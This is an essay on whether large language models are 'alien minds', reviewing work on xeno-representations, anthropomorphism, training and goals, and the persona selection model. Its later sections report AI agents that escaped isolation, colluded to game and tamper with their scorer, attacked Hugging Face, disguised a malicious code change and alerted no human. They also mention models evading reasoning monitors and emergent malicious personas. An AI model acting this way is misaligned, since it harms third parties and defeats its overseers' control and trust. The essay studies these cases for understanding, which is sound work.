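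Karpathy also does not claim that the difference must last. In a passage that lnebres quotes in *speaking with ghosts*, he suggests that further training could make ghosts more like animals, or that the two could stay as different as planes and birds. One test of his account is whether each pressure has the effect he expects. Binz and colleagues found that base models had a small advantage in predicting people's choices. This fits Karpathy's lists, because training a model to imitate people should make it more like them, while rewarding it for correct answers need not.

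Karpathy's title echoes an older idea. In *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*, Sloman (1984) proposed exploring the many different skills of people, animals and machines, along with the designs behind them. He rejected the idea of "one major boundary between things with and without minds" (quoted in Mind Matters' *AI expert*). According to Yampolskiy's *The Universe of Minds* (2014), Sloman thought the space contained many separate breaks rather than a smooth scale. Neither a bee nor an LLM is simply more of a mind than the other, because a bee can learn where the flowers are but can't discuss them, while an LLM can discuss them but keeps nothing from the conversation in its weights.

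In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) applied the idea to consciousness. He suggested that aspects of consciousness that go together in people could occur separately in a machine, so one might be aware of its surroundings but incapable of suffering.

Read the Sequences, a website of essays on rationality, makes a looser argument using a diagram in which all humans fit into a tiny dot within a vast space of possible minds. The diagram is a fair warning against assuming that any AI must resemble us. But nobody has measured distances in this space, and we can't infer from its size where a particular training method will end up. Most possible strings of letters are gibberish, but newspapers aren't, because their letters aren't chosen at random. A network trained to imitate people isn't a random draw from all possible minds either.

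### Alien in ability

An LLM can also seem alien because its strengths and weaknesses can be the reverse of a person's. Pierucci and colleagues, whose paper on "xeno-interpretability" came up earlier, find this meaning in "An alien mind", a 2026 essay by OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. Ordinary test results are relevant here, such as the contrast between LLMs' performance in olympiad mathematics and in storytelling.

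An uneven profile of abilities isn't enough to show an alien mind, since a pocket calculator's abilities are far more lopsided. The profile may also reflect developers' decisions. hsu.cy (2025) quotes Karpathy's complaint that laboratories build training tasks close to well-known benchmarks, so that models improve only there. Researchers could find out how much of the unevenness comes from such decisions by comparing models from several developers on tasks that none of the developers had trained for. A weakness in all the models would probably come from the transformer design or from learning by text prediction, while a weakness in only some would more likely reflect what each developer chose to train.

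### Alien in concepts

Using only concepts that people already have, a machine can produce an idea that people would have missed. Pierucci and colleagues cite work by Artiles and colleagues on research proposals that make scientific sense but existing research communities would be unlikely to produce. Scientists can still understand such proposals.

Pierucci and colleagues are interested in something stronger, a distinction that a model represents and uses but for which people have no adequate concept. They call this a xeno-representation. Their examples of xeno-representations are all hypothetical. In one, a single feature is active for a deceptive promise, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, a late branch that changes a program's result, and a chord sequence that avoids its expected ending. "An expectation that turns out to be wrong" roughly covers all four, but the model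 might group them by something more exact.

The paper has a mathematical argument that there are far more possible distinctions inside a network than people could ever describe. It goes as follows:

1. At any point in its computation, a network is in some state, which is a list of activations. A property is any set of such states. "All the states in which the refusal feature is above 0.5" is one property.
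2. A description is a finite string of symbols. We can put all possible descriptions in a numbered list, starting with the shortest and sorting those of equal length alphabetically. Mathematicians call a collection that fits on such a list countable.
3. If activations can take any value on a continuous scale, the network has infinitely many possible states.
4. No numbered list can contain all the properties of infinitely many states. This is a case of a theorem that Georg Cantor proved in 1891.
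5. Some properties therefore have no finite description.

The proof of the fourth step is short. Suppose somebody claims to have a complete list of properties. We pick a different state for each property on the list and build a new property by reversing the answer along the diagonal:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property 1 | **in** | out | in |
| Property 2 | in | **in** | out |
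| Property 3 | out | out | **out** |
| New property | out | out | in |

The new property differs from property 1 on state 1, from property 2 on state 2, and so on, so it can't be on the list, however long the list is.

The mathematics is correct, but it applies to almost anything. The mercury in a thermometer can stand at infinitely many heights if we treat height as continuous, so some sets of heights have no finite description either. Nobody concludes that thermometers have concepts beyond human understanding. The same is true of a single neuron's voltage, so if the argument showed that LLMs have alien concepts, it would show that our brains have them too.

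Pierucci and colleagues concede that a property can exist mathematically without the network using it. They write that most of these divisions are arbitrary cuts, accidental correlations or noise. They count something as a representation only if it reliably tracks some regularity and takes part in the model's computation. They say it is an empirical question whether any of a trained model's representations fall outside human concepts.

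Pierucci and colleagues also concede that real networks have only finitely many states, because computers store each activation with limited precision. Ten units that are either on or off have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states and 2¹⁰²⁴ properties. Each property has a finite description, which is a list marking each of the 1,024 states "in" or "out". They therefore redefine the gap in terms of the length of descriptions. Most properties have no description much shorter than the full list, and for a large network nobody could write that list down. If GPT2-XL's 1,600 activations for a token at one layer take 16 bits each, the list would have 2²⁵⁶⁰⁰ entries.

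This version has the same weakness. The weights and program of GPT2-XL fit in a file of a few gigabytes, and that file determines how the network responds to every possible state. If the network treats some states differently from others, we can describe the division by giving the file, the place in the network and the difference in response. So the network can't be using any property that would need an impossibly long description.

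However, a file of several gigabytes is not an explanation anyone can understand. Pierucci and colleagues similarly distinguish designating a representation, by giving its coordinates or a procedure for finding it, from interpreting it. Counting can't answer their question, but it remains open because a model might use a distinction that researchers can locate exactly without understanding it.

### Looking without a label

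Pierucci and colleagues' point about method is stronger than their mathematics. Interpretability researchers keep finding familiar concepts inside models, such as refusal, sentiment and truth, but most of their methods look for familiar concepts. A researcher who trains a classifier to find plural nouns in a model's activations must first label examples as singular or plural, so the classifier can't find anything else. Other methods start with a written description of a trait, such as flattery, and compare the model's activity with and without that trait. Even methods that extract features without labels are usually judged by the features that people can name afterwards.

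This bias makes the familiar findings poor evidence that everything inside a model is familiar, but it isn't evidence of anything unfamiliar. The prompts that Lindsey and colleagues' tracing couldn't explain might involve concepts nobody has or, equally, ordinary concepts in a form that the method handles badly.

To find out, Pierucci and colleagues propose starting from the model's activity and interpreting it last. A candidate structure has to meet three requirements. Researchers must be able to find it repeatedly across many texts. Changing it must have a consistent effect on the model's computation or output. And attempts to say what it means must remain weak or keep giving different answers.

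Any large change to a network's activations is likely to alter its output, so researchers must compare the change with random changes of the same size. If they search through thousands of structures, some will seem to have an effect by luck, so they should choose the candidate on one set of texts and test it on another. The paper suggests summarising the result as a Bayes factor, which compares how well two explanations predict the data. A factor of 20 would mean that the results were 20 times as probable under the explanation that the structure has a specific effect as under the explanation that any change of that size would do the same.

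Changing a structure might have a very odd effect, such as making it more likely that the first and fifteenth words of a text both contain the letter "a". That would be a strange thing for a model to represent, but it wouldn't be a xeno-representation, because we can describe it in words.

The requirement about meaning is the hardest to satisfy convincingly, because people who haven't found an interpretation may still find one. For example, Llama has units that respond both to sums and to questions about months. That grouping could have looked inexplicable, but it makes sense once we know that Llama turns August into 8.

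People can also learn new concepts. English has one basic word for the colours that Russian divides into *goluboy* and *siniy*, but an English speaker can see the difference and learn the words. In a harder case from 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues searched the chess program AlphaZero for concepts that did not appear in human games, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters using example positions. Afterwards, all four were better at finding AlphaZero's moves in new positions. Four people are a small sample, but the result suggests an addition to the test. Researchers could show people many texts in which a structure is active and many in which it isn't, then ask them to sort new ones. If people learn to do this, they have acquired something close to the concept, even if they can't put it into words. If they can't do it after long practice, and the structure continues to have a stable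 effect, the case for a concept beyond human reach would be much stronger than any we have now.

### Alien as a way of working

In January 2026, MIT Technology Review published "Meet the new biologists treating LLMs like aliens". According to its opening, which the Lifeboat Foundation reproduces, the weights of a model with 200 billion parameters, printed in 14-point type, would cover 46 square miles of paper, roughly the area of San Francisco. Nobody could understand such a model by reading its numbers. A small but growing group of researchers therefore studies LLMs the way biologists or neuroscientists study living things, according to TechSpot's *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms*.

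Used like this, "alien" describes how researchers approach the model, not what the model is. The approach is useful if it leads to discoveries, and the tracing of Claude's arithmetic suggests that it can. It also works on animals on Earth. Pierucci and colleagues point out that researchers have found rhythm, ornament and rules of combination in sperm whale calls, although they still don't know what most of the calls are for.

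The comparison with an unknown organism leaves out how freely researchers can experiment on a network, and that developers know what they trained it to do and on which data. Someone who took the metaphor too seriously might ignore what is known about the training, though an explorer of another planet would have no such information about an organism found there.

### What the metaphor gets wrong, and what it corrects

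One objection to calling LLMs alien is that they learn from human writing, and developers then train them further on human instructions and judgements. Karpathy calls LLMs humanity's "first contact" with non-animal intelligence, but says the picture is muddled because they are made from what people have produced. Pierucci and colleagues also expect a large overlap between a model's concepts and ours. A bat is much closer to us than an LLM in ancestry and anatomy, but unlike an LLM, it has learned nothing from human writing.

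This is a good argument against expecting mostly alien concepts. It is weaker against alien procedures, because text rarely records how people's brains produced it, as the example of Claude's addition suggested.

Using the phrase also assumes that there is a mind. Someone who follows Sloman could reply that this matters less than it seems, since no single line separates minds from everything else. But "mind" usually suggests a whole package, including experiences, wishes and a point of view, and Shanahan suggested that the parts of such a package can occur separately. Saying which parts a system has is more informative than calling it a mind. "Alien" isn't very informative either, because it describes only what something is not. Read the Sequences makes the same complaint about "AI", comparing it to a word for everything that isn't a duck.

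Worse, calling a model alien can become an excuse not to investigate why it does things like flatter its users. Karpathy's explanation for the flattery is that companies select models partly by what users like, which they can measure and change. The metaphor can also bring back the human comparison it was supposed to remove, because aliens in stories tend to be people with unfamiliar motives. Karpathy himself writes that an LLM "deeply craves an upvote from the average user".

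The main argument for the term "alien mind" is that people readily compare machines with humans. Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured this in research papers. They used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit better than "it" as a replacement for words such as "system" or "model". An abstract counted as anthropomorphic if a human pronoun fitted better in at least one sentence. In a large archive of papers on language technology, the share of such abstracts rose from 5% in 2007 to 11% in 2022. For more recent preprints about LLMs, the paper's text reports a rise from over 40% to 48% in two years, but the scale on its graph stops at 30%, so the upward trend is more reliable than the level. The measure also concerns only wording, and a researcher may write that a model "believes" something without meaning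 it literally.

Ibrahim and Cheng are more worried about the assumptions behind the wording, such as the idea that methods natural to people are also best for models. For example, the usual word-like tokens make models sensitive to spelling mistakes, and systems that read raw bytes show promise in avoiding this. Another example is reasoning in written steps. Hao and colleagues instead fed a model's final activations directly back in as its next input, which avoids reducing each step to a single token, but people could no longer read the reasoning.

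*Minds talk synopsis* (2026), from AISB, a British society for AI research, warns that a narrow view of minds can lead people to humanise AI and to devalue human thought as mechanical.

Ibrahim and Cheng want researchers to keep using human comparisons, which they credit with helping to inspire instruction training and step-by-step reasoning, but also to consider non-human alternatives. The word "alien" can be a useful reminder to do that, but engineers can test specific proposals, such as reading bytes and feeding back activations, without deciding whether a model is an alien or a mind.

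## Test the step from a non-human origin to non-human goals

Non-human goals are the most worrying thing people mean by "alien", since a capable system with odd concepts might still be harmless. LLMs have a non-human origin, but it isn't obvious how much we can infer from this about their goals. The best-known recent attempt to connect the two is *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist. He published it on 6 September, eight weeks after the company's AI agents had broken into another company's systems.

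### What Pachocki's argument supports

Pachocki writes that AI is "grown more than designed". Developers repeat a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times and get a system that they don't fully understand. His argument about values is brief. With one unstated premise added, it goes as follows:

1. Machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process than human intelligence.
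2. (Unstated) We expect other people to share our basic principles, and to apply them to new situations much as we would, largely because they came about in the same way we did.
3. So we can't assume that a machine holds human principles by default, or that it generalises from them as a person would.
4. Nobody has a satisfactory theory of how trained systems generalise.
5. So developers have to check a system's values by testing and monitoring it.

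Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment from value alignment. Goal alignment is whether an AI tries to achieve the goal it has been given. Value alignment is whether it sticks to general principles when its instructions are unclear or conflicting, or when it is in an unfamiliar situation. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to find a meeting room for three o'clock, and it cancels a colleague's booking to free one. It has pursued the goal but ignored a principle that most people would have applied without being told. Pachocki admits that the boundary between the two is blurry, because anyone who really cares about achieving someone's goal has to work out what that person wanted.

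The argument is good, but it shows only that we can't assume a machine shares our values, and it is easy to misread this as proof that the machine doesn't. A climber who finds an old rope on a ledge should test it before using it, but not knowing whether it will hold isn't evidence that it is rotten. Similarly, a machine's non-human origin takes away one reason for trusting its values without giving a reason to think that they are bad, or even that they differ from ours.

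Different processes can lead to the same result. Octopuses and people evolved their eyes separately, yet both use a lens to focus an image. A shared origin doesn't guarantee shared principles either, since members of the same family can hold different ones. And an LLM's origin is only partly non-human, because it learns from human writing.

The argument also doesn't imply that a machine's goals are unknowable. Pachocki writes that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. He gives no figures, but the comparison assumes that people can learn something about a model's values. He also predicts that some agents will pursue their own objectives and trick or blackmail people. He may be right, but the prediction needs evidence beyond the different origin of their intelligence. Whether a system is conscious is another separate question, since it could in principle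 have human values without any experiences, or the reverse.

Developers must therefore check what goals their models have, and Pachocki reports that OpenAI's main method is becoming less reliable. Other programs monitor the models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, and OpenAI tries not to reward or penalise that reasoning, so that training doesn't directly teach the models to hide anything. But the reasoning is now mixed with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI does have to supervise those messages. The models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down.

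### The claim that training produces alien goals

According to *IABIED Book Review*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the much stronger claim in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superintelligent AI in the near future would almost certainly cause human extinction. One step in their argument is that training is likely to give such a system goals very unlike ours.

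Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, according to Lawfare, a website about law and security. Evolution favours organisms that survive and reproduce, yet it left people craving ice cream and Doritos. Similarly, training might select for AI systems that are helpful and honest but produce ones with strange goals, which lead to dangerous behaviour only in new environments. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the result to be "an alien mechanical mind".

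The analogy rests on the fact that training by outcome rewards what a system does, so systems with different goals get the same reward if they behave the same way during training. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this by training a network to play a simple video game, CoinRun. They rewarded it for getting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the network often ran past it to the end of the level, because it had learned to go right rather than to get the coin.

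This is why good behaviour today doesn't reassure Yudkowsky and Soares. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on their book's website, argues that an AI could act nice 95% of the time for many reasons that wouldn't lead to a good future. Even nearly human values might not be enough, because a superintelligence that shared all our values except a liking for novelty might make us repeat the same "best" day for ever. The page calls this outcome implausible, because engineers skilled enough to get that close could probably prevent it.

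According to *Review of If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, the book barely justifies its claim that AI systems will be seriously misaligned however developers train them. Evolution and CoinRun both show that selection can produce unintended goals, but two examples aren't enough to establish how often this happens or how far the goals will be from the intended ones. Our ancestors also had no concept of reproductive fitness, so evolution couldn't simply make them want it and worked through hunger and lust instead. By contrast, an LLM already has some concept of honesty from its training text before developers start to reward honest answers. Honesty is therefore available as a goal, although the LLM may still learn a different one, such as saying what its assessors believe.

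*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* argues that training a model for a particular task by gradient descent, the repeated adjustment of its weights, is more like breeding animals than like natural selection. Breeders choose a trait and can see the results. They have made dogs much friendlier to people than wolves are, but breeding also has side effects, such as the breathing problems caused by pugs' flat faces.

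Another objection, from *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, is that human values change too. If any unpredictable change in values were a disaster, we should also fear our own descendants. The post suggests that Yudkowsky and Soares may regard such changes as minor because they think culture matters little compared with DNA. The question is then how large a change would be dangerous, which the evolutionary analogy doesn't answer.

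Some critics accept that AI systems may have strange drives but doubt that these must lead to disaster. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* compares such systems to image classifiers, which can be reliable enough for practical use even though adversarial examples fool them. But it also calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AI with alien drives to turn down opportunities for power.

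*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* is relatively optimistic mainly because developers don't have to build systems with long-term goals. A system that is only trying to finish today's task has less use for power over people, even if its reasons for doing the task are very odd. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* says the book relies on the opposite view but hardly argues for it. On that view, nobody can build superintelligence soon without also enabling it to develop and pursue long-term goals. This disagreement seems more important than whether the goals are human, since people with long-term plans and a great deal of power can be dangerous too.

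Even in the evolutionary analogy, the unintended goal can be explained. We like ice cream because sugar and fat were valuable to ancestors who often went short of food. If training gives an AI an unintended goal in a similar way, researchers who know how it was trained may be able to explain that goal too. Pierucci and colleagues also note that an AI's goals can differ from what people intended and still be describable in human terms.

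### A human-like character, or something behind it

Training on human text may supply whole characters as well as concepts, as Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, argue in *The Persona Selection Model*. In one of their examples, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To predict what David will do, a network needs some model of his wishes. They argue that pretraining therefore teaches it to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional people and the AIs of science fiction. Later training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to.

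On this account the LLM is like an author. Attributing wishes to the LLM may be a mistake, but attributing them to the Assistant makes sense in the way it does for a character in a novel.

The model also predicts that training an LLM to give a certain answer will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained LLMs to write computer code with security flaws that the user hadn't asked for. The LLMs then expressed a desire to harm people in conversations that had nothing to do with code. This didn't happen when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code.

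Both results make sense if each training example works as evidence about the Assistant's character. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Assistant starts with a 98% probability of being well-meaning and a 2% probability of being malicious. A well-meaning Assistant would insert a flaw unasked 1% of the time, and a malicious one 50% of the time. After one example of flawed code, the two possibilities are about equally likely, because 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098 and 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. After a second example, the Assistant is about 98% likely to be malicious. But if the user asked for the flaw, perhaps to teach a class about security, both characters would be equally likely to supply it, so the probabilities wouldn't change. Marks and colleagues think that a strict version of this account goes somewhat beyond the evidence.

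Wang and colleagues also found a feature inside GPT-4o that became more active after training of this kind, and they could increase or reduce the harmful behaviour by changing it. The same feature was active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters. Marks and colleagues warn that features carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those formed later, which would lead researchers to overestimate the support for the persona model.

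A goal can look alien and still come from human writing. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a thought about hiding its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips". Its later training probably didn't reward an interest in paperclips. But an AI that turns the world into paperclips is a standard example in writing about dangerous AI, so "making paperclips" is an obvious way to continue the thought.

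Under the persona model, an AI could therefore still be dangerous, but its dangerous behaviour would come from traits we recognise, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. The model also gives a reason to be careful with an AI's statements about its own experiences, because an Assistant based on human characters might call itself conscious whether or not it is. Marks and colleagues leave that question open.

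The "shoggoth" view puts the goals somewhere else. A shoggoth is a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, and a well-known cartoon shows one wearing a friendly mask. The mask is the Assistant, and the monster is the LLM, which has its own inscrutable goals and plays the character only to serve them. At the opposite extreme is what Marks and colleagues call the operating system view, in which the LLM runs the character but has no goals itself. The two views lead to different expectations:

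| | Operating system | Shoggoth |
|---|---|---|
| Where the goals are | In the character | In the LLM behind the character |
| Text outside a conversation | Plausible continuations with no consistent aim | May show an aim of the LLM's own |
| Unfamiliar situations | Behaviour that the character's traits explain | Behaviour that the character's traits may not explain |

Outside the usual chat format, later training seems to make little difference most of the time. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the bare text "Please write me a poem about cats", it treated the request as part of a data file and continued with several lines of formatting code instead of writing a poem. This is weak evidence against a shoggoth with strong goals, though a hidden agent might have no reason to reveal itself there.

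Another experiment is harder to reconcile with the view that an LLM only predicts text. In the prompt, a user says they will flip a coin and give Claude a probability puzzle if it lands heads, or ask for help poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. The prompt ends just before the user reports the result, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to continue the user's words rather than its own. It continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the prompt, it generally favoured the result that led to its preferred task, while the base model gave both results about equal probability. The LLM may have preferences of its own, or the Assistant's preferences may influence other text it writes. In either case, the preferences are the Assistant's familiar ones, so the result isn't evidence of alien goals.

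An AI could also mislead people without a dishonest character or a hidden monster. Suppose an LLM can play two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to answer knowledgeably but deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when someone asks about those Olympics. Neither character lies, because Bob doesn't know about them, but the system still withholds information it has. Marks and colleagues call the part that chooses between characters a router. They expect any goals it has to be simple and easy to predict from the LLM's training.

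Pachocki objects to relying on a well-chosen character because he thinks further training can distort it. He writes that a model that generally thinks "aligned" thoughts can learn motivated reasoning if developers train it hard enough on very difficult objectives. It keeps the good-sounding thoughts but adapts them to justify whatever achieves the goal. He thinks recent security incidents involving another company's model probably included an example, though he doesn't describe it.

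This is a serious objection to persona selection as a safety method, but less so as a description, since people also persuade themselves of things when they badly want a result. Marks and colleagues accept that much heavier training may produce goals that don't belong to any character, because AlphaZero mastered chess with no human characters to imitate. Their impression is that the persona model didn't become less useful during 2025, when developers greatly increased this kind of training, but they haven't measured this.

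### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that can use tools and carry out many steps without a person directing them. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, and some of their tasks were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and started working together, mostly on ways to cheat. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

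METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used an AI to classify the reasons that 100 of these agents gave in their written reasoning. Of these, 97 expressed an interest in the program that would score their work, or in getting access to it. This was the main motive for around 60. Helping other agents was mentioned by 21. The investigators didn't have time to check the classifications carefully. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says in a summary with the same title that the most common reason was to learn how the scoring program worked so they could trick it or tamper with it.

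A student who breaks into a school office to find out how an exam will be marked has much the same motive. The agents' motive was based on a mistake. They had found a way to produce the correct answers within hours, but they believed the scorer would check how they had got them, which it didn't do as far as METR knows.

Many agents wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task. One refused to take part, but ethical doubts rarely stopped the others. One agent reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were attacking Hugging Face. Yet when an agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to some data, it first asked the other agents to consent. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent dropped the idea. Pachocki writes that the agents kept to this boundary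 but clearly took other actions that went against the spirit of the values they had learned.

METR's evidence is slightly more mixed than Pachocki's account suggests. METR describes this veto as a single case. It also found an agent that submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described it as temporary diagnostics, apparently to make it look innocent, which comes close to manipulating whoever might review it. But METR found few signs of attempts to deceive people, and most of the deception it found was aimed at the automatic scorer.

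Pachocki treats the incident as a failure of generalisation, which fits the evidence. He argues that rewarding good behaviour during training works well on average but depends on which situations the training covers. The agents might have learned not to manipulate people without learning the broader principle of respecting other people's property, which also rules out breaking into their computers.

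That doesn't show what was behind the behaviour. On the persona model, the agents may have taken on the character of a hacking crew, whose members are loyal to one another and have rules about what they won't do. On the shoggoth view, the agents' ethical doubts may have belonged to the mask, while a drive to satisfy scorers came from the LLM behind it. Such a drive would also fit Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, as an AI's equivalent of a taste for ice cream. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the others, which fits both a loyal crew and a drive for as many agents as possible to pass. Both explanations are flexible enough to account for nearly anything the agents did.

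Researchers could test these explanations by making predictions in advance. If a character's traits caused the rule-breaking, those traits should also appear in unrelated work, such as giving advice, and suppressing the features that represent them should reduce the rule-breaking. If a separate drive to satisfy scorers caused it, the rule-breaking should depend on whether there is a score to gain, whichever character the model is playing. METR couldn't run such tests because it had no access to the main model involved. The scope it had agreed with OpenAI also didn't cover how the behaviour arose during training.

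### How people break rules

People are selective about which rules they break too. In the 1920s the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal. A child's honesty in one situation only weakly predicted the same child's honesty in another. Pressure to complete a task can also override people's principles. In 1973 John Darley and Daniel Batson sent seminary students to another building to give a short talk. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those in a hurry, even though some of them were about to talk about the Good Samaritan.

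Selective rule-breaking is therefore not evidence of an alien mind, since we would expect it from a human-like mind too. We might learn more from which rules the agents kept. Most people would probably consider breaking into a company's servers much worse than sending a researcher an unwanted email, but the agents who discussed the email ruled it out while the break-in went ahead. Criminal hackers might make the same choice, though, so it may be less strange than it seems. Researchers could test this by describing the same situation to people, including the impossible task and the peers who were already cheating, and asking what they would refuse to do.

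It is perhaps stranger that no agent reported the others. METR searched about 1,300 records of agents' activity and found only three to six agents that had considered alerting a human, none of which tried to. If 700 people had joined a break-in that many of them knew was wrong, we would expect at least one to tell somebody. But most of the agents were copies of one model, so a single flaw in its judgement could affect hundreds of them at once, even if its values were entirely human.
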